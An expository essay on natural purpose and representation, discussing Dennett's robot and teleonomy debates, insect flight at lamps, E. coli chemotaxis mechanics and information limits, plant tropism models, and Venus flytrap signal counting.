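2. The robot is a machine built to preserve its sleeping owner, so its purposes are borrowed.
3. Organisms, including people, are products of a design process that primarily benefited their genes, so they are related to their genes as the robot is to its owner.
4. Therefore the purposes of organisms, including people, are borrowed too.

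The third premise comes from Richard Dawkins, who called organisms "survival machines" for their genes. It makes the conclusion strange, because genes can't want or represent anything. Dennett accepted this, but argued that people still have purposes, because a purpose can be as real as any other without being original.

Dennett illustrated one consequence with a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting an American quarter now counts as an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that if the machine had arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing. He held that when a device's history supports two interpretations equally well, no further fact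 makes one of them correct, and that the same is true of human thoughts.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers simply dismissed his suggestion in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", even though the biology behind it was not controversial. But an opponent can accept all the biology and still reject the comparison in the third premise. The sleeper had purposes to pass on. If genes have none, perhaps any purposes organisms have must come from somewhere else.

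The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a new robot would have only the purposes its engineers assigned, but that its internal states might acquire functions of their own as it learned from experience. Dennett replied that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give a state a function within one lifetime, selection can do so over many generations.

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this and surely doesn't know the reason, which is that the other chicks would compete with it for food. Dennett called such a reason "free-floating", a term I find useful because it lets us state the reason without attributing it to the chick.

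### Does self-maintenance make a difference?

Others trace purposes to the way organisms maintain themselves. A bacterium continually rebuilds its own membrane and the enzymes that do the rebuilding, a process called autopoiesis, or self-making. On this view, an organism's activities matter to the organism itself because it would cease to exist without them. A robot lawnmower, by contrast, doesn't make its own blades, and it cuts grass for the gardener's benefit.

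*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Suppose that each combination of things an organism senses at a given moment leads to one behaviour, and that a computer could calculate which. If so, a program could contain every response in advance. Desmond describes natural selection as a long process of "pre-decision" that could have produced such a program. Self-maintenance would then consist of many inherited rules working together, and a sophisticated automaton could follow them too.

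Dennett's robot already finds its own energy and avoids damage. If its owner added a workshop where it could replace its parts, it would maintain itself even better, but still to keep the owner alive. Evolved behaviour does not always serve self-maintenance either. A Pacific salmon, for example, stops feeding, swims upriver, spawns and dies.

The objection is correct that a bacterium is itself worse off when it finds no food, whereas a broken lawnmower is a problem for the gardener. This is a reason to say that the bacterium has interests of its own, but not that anything inside it represents them.

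Desmond proposes that an organism acts for itself when its inherited rules leave several options open and it settles on one. This drops the assumption that each input has a single response. But a machine with a random number generator can also pick one of several options, so a defender has to explain what else the organism does.

### Does an evolved program contain the goal?

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the apparent purposefulness of organisms. He wanted to separate this purposefulness from older ideas of teleology, such as the belief that evolution follows a plan. A biologist could then say that a salmon's journey has a goal without saying that evolution has one.

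Ernst Mayr gave the word a more specific meaning. According to Okasha, Mayr thought that a teleonomic process is guided by an evolved program and has an endpoint that stops the process when the organism reaches it. The program exists before the behaviour begins, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. Mayr distinguished closed programs, fixed by the genes, from open ones, which learning can modify. He thought that what matters is the program that starts a process, and that negative feedback only makes the process more precise.

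A program can encode the instructions for reaching a goal without encoding the goal itself. Mayr also held that encoding the instructions was enough to encode the goal, but the blue-shooting robot has a complete set of instructions, none of which represents a world without blue. A recipe can likewise specify when to stir and when to stop without describing the finished dish. Some programs do store an endpoint, as a thermostat stores a temperature, so we have to examine a program to find out whether it does.

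Nagel objected that Mayr's definition covers too much, including the knee reflex. Mayr tried to exclude processes that run automatically, but Nagel replied that doing so consistently would also exclude clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel's main complaint was that nobody judges whether behaviour is goal-directed by inspecting its program. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise something need not be what makes it that thing. We can recognise gold by its colour, for example, without thinking that its colour makes it gold.

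Okasha's own doubts are about the genetic program. Genes matter to all the processes that Mayr described, but whether a gene is active often depends on outside conditions. Calling the program "open" doesn't solve the problem, because Mayr still needs the program to start the process. Okasha concludes that it is at best a metaphor, and one that favours genetic causes over environmental ones without good reason. This doesn't affect the argument about crickets, which requires only that offspring tend to inherit the behaviour.

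### When the goal and the function differ

Wright argued that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function, a distinction that Mayr's examples make easy to miss. Wright's plankton track light but benefit in another way. Okasha thinks the benefit is probably safety from predators rather than oxygen, but agrees that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal.

Wright also thought that the function could be a later consequence of the goal. Okasha is less sure. Suppose that a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, which in turn brings about a benefit *c*:

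*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal to reproduce, so does *g*, because *g* leads to *c*. We could therefore call either one the function, and the choice is partly convention. Light and safety from predators are related differently. Keeping the light constant makes the plankton safer only because predators happen to have trouble finding them in dim water.

A rule can therefore fail in two ways. It can still achieve its result after that result has stopped being very useful, as when our taste for sugar gets us sugar that no longer does us much good. It can also depend on a cue that has stopped being reliable. This happens to plankton under a lamp, where light is no longer a guide to danger, and insects at a lamp have the same kind of problem.

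### Why insects circle lamps

People have proposed several explanations for why insects gather around a porch light. The insects may mistake the lamp for the moon and try to navigate by it, or head for it as they would for a gap in the leaves. Its heat may attract them, or its glare may blind them. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* by recording insects' flights in three dimensions.

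Their explanation is the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back toward the brightest part of its surroundings. For most of the history of insect flight, the sky was the brightest part, even at night, so the reflex kept insects upright. A lamp can be brighter than the night sky and off to one side or below.

An insect's wings push it forward and in the direction its back faces. If a lamp is on its left, the insect rolls left, its wings pull it left, and it circles with the lamp still on its left. If it is flying away from the lamp, turning its back to the light tips its nose up, so it climbs steeply and stalls. If it flies over the lamp, it turns upside down and dives.

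Fabian and colleagues saw all three patterns in 477 field recordings of insects from ten orders in Costa Rica. In the laboratory, they attached tiny reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and tracked them inside a tent two metres across. They measured how far each insect banked, or tilted sideways, first under diffuse light from above and then near a lamp. They also scored the direction of the tilt from −1, directly away from the lamp, to 1, directly toward it.

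| Insect | Median bank under diffuse light | Median bank near a lamp | Tilt toward the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common darter dragonfly | 11.9° | 43.8° | 0.84 |
| Migrant hawker dragonfly | 20.2° | 29.3° | 0.79 |
| Yellow underwing moths | 13.9° | 48.0° | 0.82 |
| Lorquin's atlas moth | 8.7° | 30.7° | 0.82 |

In darkness the darters scored only 0.17. The hawker figures come from just two animals, but the pattern is the same in all four rows.

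The researchers used a white sheet to test whether the position of the light mattered, beyond its presence. Insects flying over a lit sheet on the ground flipped and crashed. When the researchers stretched a sheet overhead and lit it from below, insects flew along underneath it without circling. If the insects were drawn to light, they should have flown up to the bright sheet.

Researchers tested the moon theory by switching between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect that steers by a lamp as if it were the moon should keep it on the same side of its body. Of the 37 insects that moved to the second lamp, 25 reversed direction. The researchers also simulated 300 flights with randomly chosen settings. Simulated insects with the tilting reflex typically stayed near the lamp, while those without it flew away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

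The reflex works properly at the lamp, like the thermostat beside the reading lamp. It keeps the insect's back to the light, but that no longer keeps the insect upright. Insects below the lamp often righted themselves, then climbed above it and flipped again. Even flies, which have organs for sensing rotation, crashed when ultraviolet light came from below. Those organs detect how fast a fly is turning but not which way is up.

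Vinegar flies and three oleander hawkmoths flew normally over the lights, although lamps do trap oleander hawkmoths in the wild. These insects may use other cues to stay upright, at least some of the time. Fabian and colleagues don't know why insects fail to tilt toward the moon when it is low in the sky.

Some later results are harder to explain by the reflex. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* reports that, in indoor tests, 33.3 per cent of male moths of one species flew directly toward a lamp, compared with 0.6 per cent of females that were not laying eggs. Tilting can bring an insect closer to a lamp, but it doesn't by itself explain such a large difference between the sexes. The claim that insects don't steer straight at lights may not hold for every species.

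The reflex also may not explain what happens farther away. Imperial College London's *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light* quotes Fabian saying that the team knows what happens at one metre but not at 100. In *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024) released moths near streetlights, 85 metres away according to the University of Würzburg, and tracked them by radar. Only 4 per cent flew to a light. Yet the lights made the moths' paths more winding even beyond the area they lit, and the effect on one group depended on whether the moon was up, which suggests that navigation matters at that range. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* found that fall armyworm moths headed away from the brighter part of the sky. The tilting reflex is a good explanation of the circling, but not of everything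 that artificial light does to insects.

An engineer who saw a drone circling a lamp would give it a better gravity sensor, whereas selection can only favour existing variants that do better around lamps. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, studied city populations of the spindle ermine moth that had reportedly evolved a weaker tendency to fly to light. They found that the moths' wings had also changed. City moths may therefore visit fewer lamps partly because they fly less, even if their response to light is unchanged.

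## How bacteria swim toward food

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has no nervous system, but it swims toward sugars and amino acids and gathers where they are plentiful. Biologists call this chemotaxis. They have worked out its mechanism in far more detail than the cricket's, so we can check directly whether any part of it represents food.

The cell swims by turning several long filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new direction. The cell can control only how long it swims before tumbling, so it can't steer toward food.

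### One cycle, from receptor to reset

Suppose that a run takes the cell into water with slightly more aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it. In the pathway that *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* and *Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* describe, the change passes through the cell in five steps:

1. Receptor: more aspartate binds to receptors in the cell's membrane, and this tends to switch them off.
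2. Kinase: the receptors control an enzyme called CheA, a kinase, which attaches phosphate to proteins. With more receptors off, CheA works more slowly.
3. Messenger: CheA normally passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts through the cell. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so when CheA slows down, phosphorylated CheY soon becomes scarce.
4. Motor: phosphorylated CheY makes a motor more likely to turn clockwise. With less of it about, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run lasts longer.
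5. Reset: over the next several seconds, an enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more likely to switch on. A second enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups, but it needs phosphate from CheA and so has slowed down too. CheA returns to its usual activity, although the aspartate is still there.

If aspartate falls, CheA becomes more active and the cell is more likely to tumble, until CheB has removed enough methyl groups to return CheA to its normal activity. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* divides the pathway into a fast module that senses and a slow one that adapts. The cell needs both because the delay between them lets it compare the present with the recent past.

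The signal also grows on its way to the motor. Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces many of the original experiments, shows how steeply the motor responds. If *y* is the concentration of phosphorylated CheY, a motor spends roughly this share of its time turning clockwise:

*y*¹⁰ / (*y*¹⁰ + *K*¹⁰), where *K* is about 3 micromolar

When *y* equals *K*, the share is 50 per cent. If *y* falls by a tenth, the share drops to about 26 per cent. Such amplification helps the cell respond when the proportion of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

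### Why the cell compares over time

A larger animal might compare the concentration of an attractant at its two ends. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated that a bacterium would struggle to do this. In a gradient that bacteria follow strongly, the concentration at the two ends of a cell differs by only one part in 10,000. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, a small sample of water beside one end would hold about 60 molecules of attractant, and random motion would typically change that number by about 8. This random variation would be more than a thousand times as large as the difference between the two ends.

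Macnab and Koshland then tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They used *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way, and a mixing device that moved the cells from one uniform solution to another in a fifth of a second. When serine, another attractant, rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam smoothly and rarely tumbled. This lasted as long as five minutes after some increases. When serine fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, the cells tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover. Their swimming did not change when the concentration stayed the same.

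By the time the cells were observed, the solution was uniform, so they could not have been detecting a difference in concentration between their two ends. The experiment is also a perturbation test, because the cells kept swimming straight after the increase even though this did not take them anywhere better.

A model by Mark Schnitzer and colleagues, which Lecuit works through, shows that cells would not gather around food if they tumbled less wherever there was more of it, without comparing levels over time. Cells that rarely tumble in a rich patch also leave it easily. If all cells swim at the same speed, the number crossing any boundary depends only on how crowded each side is, so they end up evenly spread. Blair's *Reactive Agents* (2018), a lecture on agents that act only on what they currently perceive and can't remember, lists chemotaxis alongside Braitenberg's vehicles. *E. coli*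 is similar to these agents, but it needs a short memory to compare food levels.

### Longer runs in the right direction

In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed individual *E. coli* with a microscope that moved the whole chamber to keep one swimming cell in focus. Without a chemical gradient, ordinary cells swam at an average of 14.2 micrometres a second. Runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. Each tumble turned the cell by an average of 68 degrees, somewhat less than the 90 degrees expected if the new direction were random.

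Berg and Brown then put a thin tube of attractant into the chamber and tracked cells near its mouth. They compared the cells' runs with those they expected at the same concentration without a gradient.

| Attractant | Direction of run | Mean run | Expected without a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serine | Up the gradient | 2.19 s | 1.48 s |
| Serine | Down the gradient | 1.40 s | 1.45 s |
| Aspartate | Up the gradient | 1.07 s | 0.82 s |
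| Aspartate | Down the gradient | 0.80 s | 0.82 s |

Runs up the gradient were longer than expected, while runs down it were about normal. The direction a cell took after a tumble did not depend on the direction of the gradient. Atlas of Science's *how bacteria swim*, a first-person account of the tracking work, calls *E. coli* an optimist because it responds to improving conditions but not to worsening ones. This description applies only to gentle gradients, since the much larger drop in serine in Macnab and Koshland's experiment did make cells tumble.

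Even a small difference in run length is enough to move a cell toward food. Suppose that a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, with runs of 1.2 seconds up the gradient and 1.0 seconds down it:

- up: 20 × 1.2 = 24 micrometres
- down: 20 × 1.0 = 20 micrometres
- net gain: 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds of running, or about 1.8 micrometres a second

The cell climbs the gradient at only 9 per cent of its swimming speed. It swims 11 millimetres to climb one, which takes about nine minutes. In open water most runs cross the gradient at an angle. If run length varies smoothly between 1.2 seconds straight up and 1.0 seconds straight down, the cell climbs a third as fast, at about 0.6 micrometres a second. Berg and Brown estimated that their own cells drifted up the gradient at about 2.0 micrometres a second in serine and 0.9 in aspartate.

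### How the receptors reset

A cell that climbs a gradient soon meets much more aspartate than it started with. If its receptors simply stayed off, it couldn't detect any further increase. Let *a* be CheA's activity and *m* the average number of methyl groups on a receptor. In the simplest model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *R*, and CheB removes them at a rate proportional to CheA's activity:

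d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *Ba*

Methylation stops changing only when *a* = *R*/*B*. This ratio does not depend on the concentration of aspartate, so CheA returns to the same activity at any steady concentration, as long as the receptors have room for more methyl groups.

For example, if *R* is 1 and *B* is 2, the resting activity is 0.5. If aspartate then lowers *a* to 0.3, d*m*/d*t* becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the added methyl groups raise the activity back to 0.5. Lecuit describes CheR as working only on inactive receptors. In that case, the first term becomes *R*(1 − *a*) and the resting activity is *R*/(*R* + *B*), which also doesn't depend on the concentration.

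Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a fuller model of this kind in 1997. They argued that the exact return comes from the way the reactions are connected, so the cell doesn't need precise amounts of each enzyme. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues recognised the arrangement as integral feedback, which engineers use to remove steady errors. If *a*\* is the resting activity, the equation gives:

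*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *B* ∫ (*a*\* − *a*) d*t*

Methylation adds up every past deviation from *a*\*, so the correction continues until no deviation is left.

Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea in 1999 by changing how much CheR the cells made, in some cases to about fifty times the normal level. This changed the cells' resting rate of tumbling and the time they took to adapt, but they still returned accurately to their own resting rate after a dose of aspartate. The equation predicts this, because changing *R* changes *R*/*B* without making it depend on concentration. Serine fits the equation less well, since Berg and Brown found that runs stayed longer than normal in a uniform solution of serine, but not in one of aspartate.

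Robert Weis and Koshland showed that cells need the reset to climb. Normal cells gathered at the top of a gentle aspartate gradient, but mutants without working CheR and CheB did not. Three strains that could adapt all climbed well, although their motors turned clockwise 18, 37 and 56 per cent of the time. So cells can climb with quite different levels of resting activity, provided that each returns to its own level.

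### What the memory holds

The cell's memory is the methylation of its receptors. In the standard model, over the range of concentrations where the receptors work best, CheA's activity depends on one quantity:

*N* ln(*c*/*K*ᵢ) − *E*(*m*)

Here *c* is the concentration, *K*ᵢ is a constant for the receptor, *N* is the number of receptors that switch together, and *E* increases with methylation. Once the cell has adapted, this quantity is back at its resting value, so *E*(*m*) has risen by the same amount as *N* ln *c*. Methylation therefore records the logarithm of the recent concentration.

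This is why the cell responds to proportional changes. If *N* is 5 and CheA is half active, a sudden 10 per cent rise in aspartate lowers its activity to 38 per cent, whether the concentration goes from 10 to 11 micromolar or from 20 to 22.

The record is also short. In 1982 Steven Block, Jeffrey Segall and Berg fixed cells to glass and gave them brief pulses of attractant. The motors were more likely than usual to turn counterclockwise for about a second after a pulse, then less likely than usual for about three seconds. This means the cell compares the last second with the few seconds before it. The two effects were equal in size, so a constant concentration cancels out. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured a typical adaptation time of 7.4 seconds in 1 micromolar aspartate.

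The cell's memory holds only a rough average of recent food concentration. It doesn't record where the cell has been, which way it is facing or where the food was richest, so a cell that overshoots the best spot has no record of how to get back. Its runs are no longer lengthened by a rising concentration, and random turns bring it back.

The memory also does not hold a target concentration of food. The resting activity *R*/*B* is a set value, like a thermostat setting, but it applies to CheA's activity rather than to food. A cell that has adapted to plain water reaches the same value as a cell in rich broth, even though the cell in water may be starving. *E. coli* is therefore goal-directed in the broad sense, since it reaches food from many starting points, but in chemotaxis it behaves as a scripted agent whose rule uses information from the past few seconds.

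### Attractants the cell can't use

Before 1969 many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from food. Julius Adler tested this by dipping a thin tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, waiting an hour and counting the bacteria inside. The results, which Lecuit reproduces, showed that the bacteria were attracted to some chemicals that didn't nourish them and not to some that did.

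Mutants without the three genes needed to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam toward it in large numbers. Normal cells can live on glycerol but did not swim toward it. They swam strongly toward serine but not toward pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use for energy. Other mutants of Adler's metabolised a particular attractant normally but no longer swam toward it.

The galactose mutants kept swimming toward the sugar during an hour in which they got nothing from it, because the galactose receptor responds to the molecule and not to its benefits. *E. coli*'s metabolism does have some influence on its swimming. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* lists five receptors, and later research linked one of the scarcer ones, Aer, to the cell's energy supply. But Aer affects the same choice between running and tumbling, and the cell doesn't learn from it that galactose has become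 useless.

Bacteria can also appear to predict the future. *E. coli* passing through a mammal's gut usually encounters lactose before maltose, another sugar. Amir Mitchell and colleagues (2009) found that lactose switches on some of the genes for using maltose before maltose arrives, but maltose does not switch on the genes for using lactose. Early exposure to lactose helped the cells when maltose arrived. The researchers compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that came before food.

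However, a dog that keeps getting the signal without the food will itself stop salivating. Mitchell and colleagues found that bacterial populations that had evolved in the laboratory with lactose, but without maltose following it, had lost the anticipatory response. Cells that didn't prepare for maltose presumably saved resources and left more descendants, so the response disappeared through selection, without any cell learning anything.

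### How much information the cell uses

Molecules reach the receptors at random, so even a perfect detector would sometimes give the wrong result about whether the concentration was rising. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell calculated the limit that this randomness sets on accuracy, and argued that bacteria come close to it.

Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much information CheA's activity in *E. coli* carries about the current rate of change in the logarithm of aspartate concentration. To do this, they held cells still, changed the aspartate around them in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to measure CheA's activity in each cell. They also measured how much the activity fluctuated when the aspartate stayed constant. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried only about 1 per cent of the information available from the arriving molecules. In the steepest gradient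 they considered, it carried about 10 per cent. Most of the noise in CheA's activity came from the cell's own chemistry.

In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits of information a second. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit when both answers are equally likely, so the cell would need about 100 seconds to answer one. During a single run, it gets very little information about whether conditions are improving.

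*E. coli* still climbs toward food, and *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) notes that simulated cells using all the available information climbed only a few times faster. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) explains that *E. coli* succeeds because it never estimates which way the food lies. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. A slime mould cell does estimate a direction, and its errors don't cancel. If it heads 30 degrees too far left, it loses 13 per cent of its progress, and if it heads 30 degrees too far right on the next attempt, it loses another 13 per cent.

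Endres's argument may seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Mattingly and colleagues that *E. coli* climbs at close to the maximum speed possible with the information it has, which implies that better information should help it climb faster. Both could be right if a less noisy cell could safely respond more strongly to each change, because Endres's calculation keeps the strength of the response fixed. Endres proposes experiments that vary the noise and measure the drift, which could help resolve the apparent conflict.

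Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection has not produced a better sensor. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, and extra accuracy might use more energy than it was worth. Whatever the reason, a cell's success in reaching food is poor evidence that it has detailed information about the food.

### Do bacteria know anything?

Some biologists nevertheless credit bacteria with knowledge or cognition. Dennis Bray argued in *Wetware* (2009) that networks of proteins carry out computations, and that cells have evolved to embody an image of the world around them. Pamela Lyon argued in *The cognitive cell* (2015) that bacteria have cognition, meaning the processes by which an organism detects, values and responds to its surroundings so that it can survive and reproduce. On this view, sensing, memory and anticipation are much older than nervous systems,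 and *E. coli* has simple versions of all three.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew the line much higher in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). Paramecia are single-celled swimmers, larger and more complex than bacteria. Fodor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A paramecium responds only to properties, such as the brightness of light, that laws of nature connect to its sensors.
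2. People can also respond to properties that no such law connects to their senses. Somebody can refuse a banknote because it is forged, although forgeries have no particular look in common.
3. To explain the second kind of response we need mental representations, but we don't need them to explain the first.

By this distinction, Adler's results clearly group *E. coli* with the paramecium. The concentration of serine affects a receptor in a lawful way, but the property of being nourishing does not, since glycerol is also nourishing and does not attract the cell.

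Fodor's standard may be too strict for representation in general. Vision scientists routinely say that brain cells represent edges or brightness, which also affect the eye in lawful ways. By that looser standard, methylation could represent the recent concentration of aspartate, because it varies with concentration, the cell uses it, and it is briefly out of date after a sudden change. Bray and Lyon could reasonably call this a small piece of knowledge. But knowing how much aspartate there was a few seconds ago is very different from representing food as something to reach.

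Lyon's definition also requires the cell to value things. *E. coli* prefers serine to glycerol, but a mutant that can't use galactose is still attracted to it. Whether to call such a fixed preference "valuing" is largely a choice about words, and both sides can accept all the experimental results.

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) respond to the claim that living things have motives of their own but programs can't. They argue that a bacterium follows rules just as a program does, because its state and the forces acting on it determine everything it does. In their view, things matter to a system from its own point of view only if it can interpret itself as having goals, and nothing in the chemotaxis pathway makes that interpretation.

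They also think that human behaviour comes from mechanisms that follow rules. If they are right, "it only follows rules" can't be a reason to deny that bacteria have goals, because it would equally be a reason to deny that people have them. A better reason is that *E. coli*'s swimming rules operate on receptor activity and methylation, neither of which stands for the food that the swimming usually finds.

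## How plants grow toward light and respond to touch

A seedling can compare the two sides of its body, which *E. coli* is too small to do. Light that reaches a shoot from the left gets dimmer as it passes through the tissue, so the right side is darker. The darker side grows faster, so the shoot bends toward the light, which biologists call phototropism. Plants also bend in response to gravity, and a few move when something touches them.

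### From the tip to the bend

In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis described experiments on grass seedlings. Young grass pushes up through soil inside a sheath called a coleoptile, which bends toward light mostly below its tip. When the Darwins put an opaque cap over the tip, the coleoptile stayed roughly upright, although light still fell on the part that normally bends. When they covered the lower part and left the tip bare, the coleoptile still bent toward the light. They concluded that the tip detects the light and that some influence travels down from it.

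Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, identify that influence as auxin, a plant hormone. In a coleoptile lit from the left, the response has four steps:

1. Detection: proteins called phototropins absorb blue light, and those on the left absorb more of it.
2. Signal: auxin flows down from the tip, and the uneven light shifts some of the flow to the right.
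3. Growth: auxin makes the cells of a shoot lengthen, so the right side grows faster.
4. Bend: the longer side pushes the tip over to the left. If the right side of a shoot 2 millimetres thick becomes 0.5 millimetres longer than the left, the shoot bends by 0.5/2 = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

As the tip turns toward the light, its two sides become more evenly lit and the difference in growth shrinks, so this is negative feedback. The light gradient across the shoot seems to drive the response, since coleoptiles bent more when researchers used dyes to make the gradient steeper. But the seedling stem of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed common in laboratories, doesn't rely on its tip and has light receptors all along the part that grows.

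Bending toward light helps a plant because its leaves use light to make sugar. Leaves can use red light as well as blue, but phototropins respond mainly to blue. A seedling between a blue lamp and a brighter red one would probably bend toward the blue lamp, even if the red one would let it make more sugar, much as *E. coli* ignores glycerol.

### How a tilted shoot rights itself

If somebody knocks over a potted plant, its shoots curve upward again, even in the dark. Some cells in a shoot contain dense grains that sink to the lowest side of the cell. The hormone auxin then moves to the lower side of the shoot, which grows faster. In *Inclination not force is sensed by plants during shoot gravitropism*, Chauvet, Pouliquen and colleagues put four species in a centrifuge and found that the response depended on the angle of tilt, not the strength of gravity.

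The simplest rule would be that each part of the shoot bends upward at a rate that depends on its tilt. Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, compared mathematical models with the movements of 11 species and found that this rule wasn't enough. The simplest equation that fitted was:

∂*C*/∂*t* = −*βA* − *γC*

Here *A* is the tilt of a short piece of the shoot, measured from the vertical, and *C* is its curvature, or how quickly the tilt changes along the shoot. The tilt term, −*βA*, bends a leaning piece back toward the vertical. The self-straightening term, −*γC*, reduces any bend, whichever way the piece leans. A shoot must therefore sense its own curvature, which biologists call proprioception.

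Suppose that a clamp holds the base of a straight shoot at 30 degrees from the vertical, and that the shoot has no self-straightening term. The pieces near the clamp can never become vertical, so they go on bending. This swings everything above them past the vertical, and the upper pieces then bend back the other way. Bastien, Moulia and colleagues (2012), in *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants*, solved this case exactly. At distance *s* from the base, the tilt at time *t* is:

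*A*(*s*, *t*) = *A*₀ *J*₀(2√(*βst*))

*A*₀ is the starting tilt, and *J*₀ is a Bessel function, which starts at 1 and then swings above and below zero in slowly shrinking waves. For a shoot of length *L*, the tip first points straight up when *βLt* reaches about 1.4. At 3.7 it leans 12 degrees the other way, and at 12.3 it leans 9 degrees to its original side. The curvature at the base keeps increasing in proportion to time, and the shoot develops more and more waves without ever settling.

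With the self-straightening term, the shoot settles into a simple curve:

*A*(*s*) = *A*₀ e^(−*βs*/*γ*)

At that point the two terms cancel everywhere along the shoot. The tip's final tilt depends on a single number, *B* = *βL*/*γ*, where *L* is now the length of the part that can bend. If *B* is 3, the tip of the clamped shoot ends up 30 × e⁻³ = 1.5 degrees from the vertical. Some shoots still overshoot on the way, but the swings die out.

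Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2014) explain in *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism* that growth makes it harder for a shoot to straighten. When a curved piece lengthens equally on both sides, it keeps its curvature, so its far end tilts further. Older tissue stops growing and keeps whatever bend it has. In simulations with weak self-straightening, a shoot that grew along its whole length never settled, and one that grew only near the tip was left with permanent waves. Every plant they checked had strong enough self-straightening to avoid these problems, and most had a *B* between 2 and 5.

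Shoots also straighten when gravity can't guide them. A clinostat slowly rotates a plant so that no side stays lowest. If researchers briefly shine light on one side of the rotating plant, it bends and then straightens again. *Active shape control by plants in dynamic environments* (2023) describes this self-straightening as a form of damping, and finds that without self-straightening, a rotating shoot would never reach a steady shape.

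The final shape isn't stored anywhere in the shoot, which ends up neither perfectly vertical nor perfectly straight. The same is true when light and gravity pull in different directions. Bastien and colleagues add a light term to the equation, with a sensitivity *ν*. If a lamp shines from an angle *A*ₚ, the tip tends toward:

*νA*ₚ / (*β* + *ν*)

If the plant is equally sensitive to light and gravity and the lamp is 40 degrees from the vertical, the tip settles at about 20 degrees. No part of the plant needs to represent that angle, because it is where the two responses cancel. Some organs, however, grow at a steady angle to gravity, and the equation for their growth needs an extra set value. This value is more like the setting on a thermostat, although it is an angle rather than an amount of light.

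### How a Venus flytrap counts

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets extra nutrients by digesting insects. Each trap is a leaf tip with two lobes and about six trigger hairs. Bending a hair sets off an action potential, a brief electrical signal that spreads across the trap. In *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016) recorded an average of 63 of these signals in the first hour after a trap caught a cricket. They then imitated a cricket by touching the hairs up to 60 times, and measured gene activity four hours after the first touch.

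| Number of signals | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trap stays open |
| 2 | The trap shuts within a fraction of a second, and genes that respond to the touch hormone jasmonate change their activity |
| 5 | Genes for digestive enzymes become clearly more active |
| 5 to 60 | A gene for taking up sodium from the prey becomes up to 60 times as active |

The trap shuts only if the second signal comes soon after the first. Böhm and colleagues put the limit at 15 to 20 seconds, while *The power of ionic movements in plants* (2025) puts it at 30. The first signal must leave something behind that fades in that time. *Abundance of Cysteine Endopeptidase Dionain in Digestive Fluid of Venus Flytrap* (2014) notes that electric pulses too weak to shut the trap on their own can do so if repeated. So the trap probably adds up a quantity that leaks away, and "counting" is a loose description. For example,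 if each signal added 1 unit, the total halved every 20 seconds, and the trap shut at 1.5, a second signal would shut it only if it came within 20 seconds of the first.

After the trap had shut, Böhm and colleagues touched the hairs only once a minute, and the effects still added up, so digestion must depend on a longer record. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* (2020) reports that one touch sometimes produces two signals and shuts the trap.

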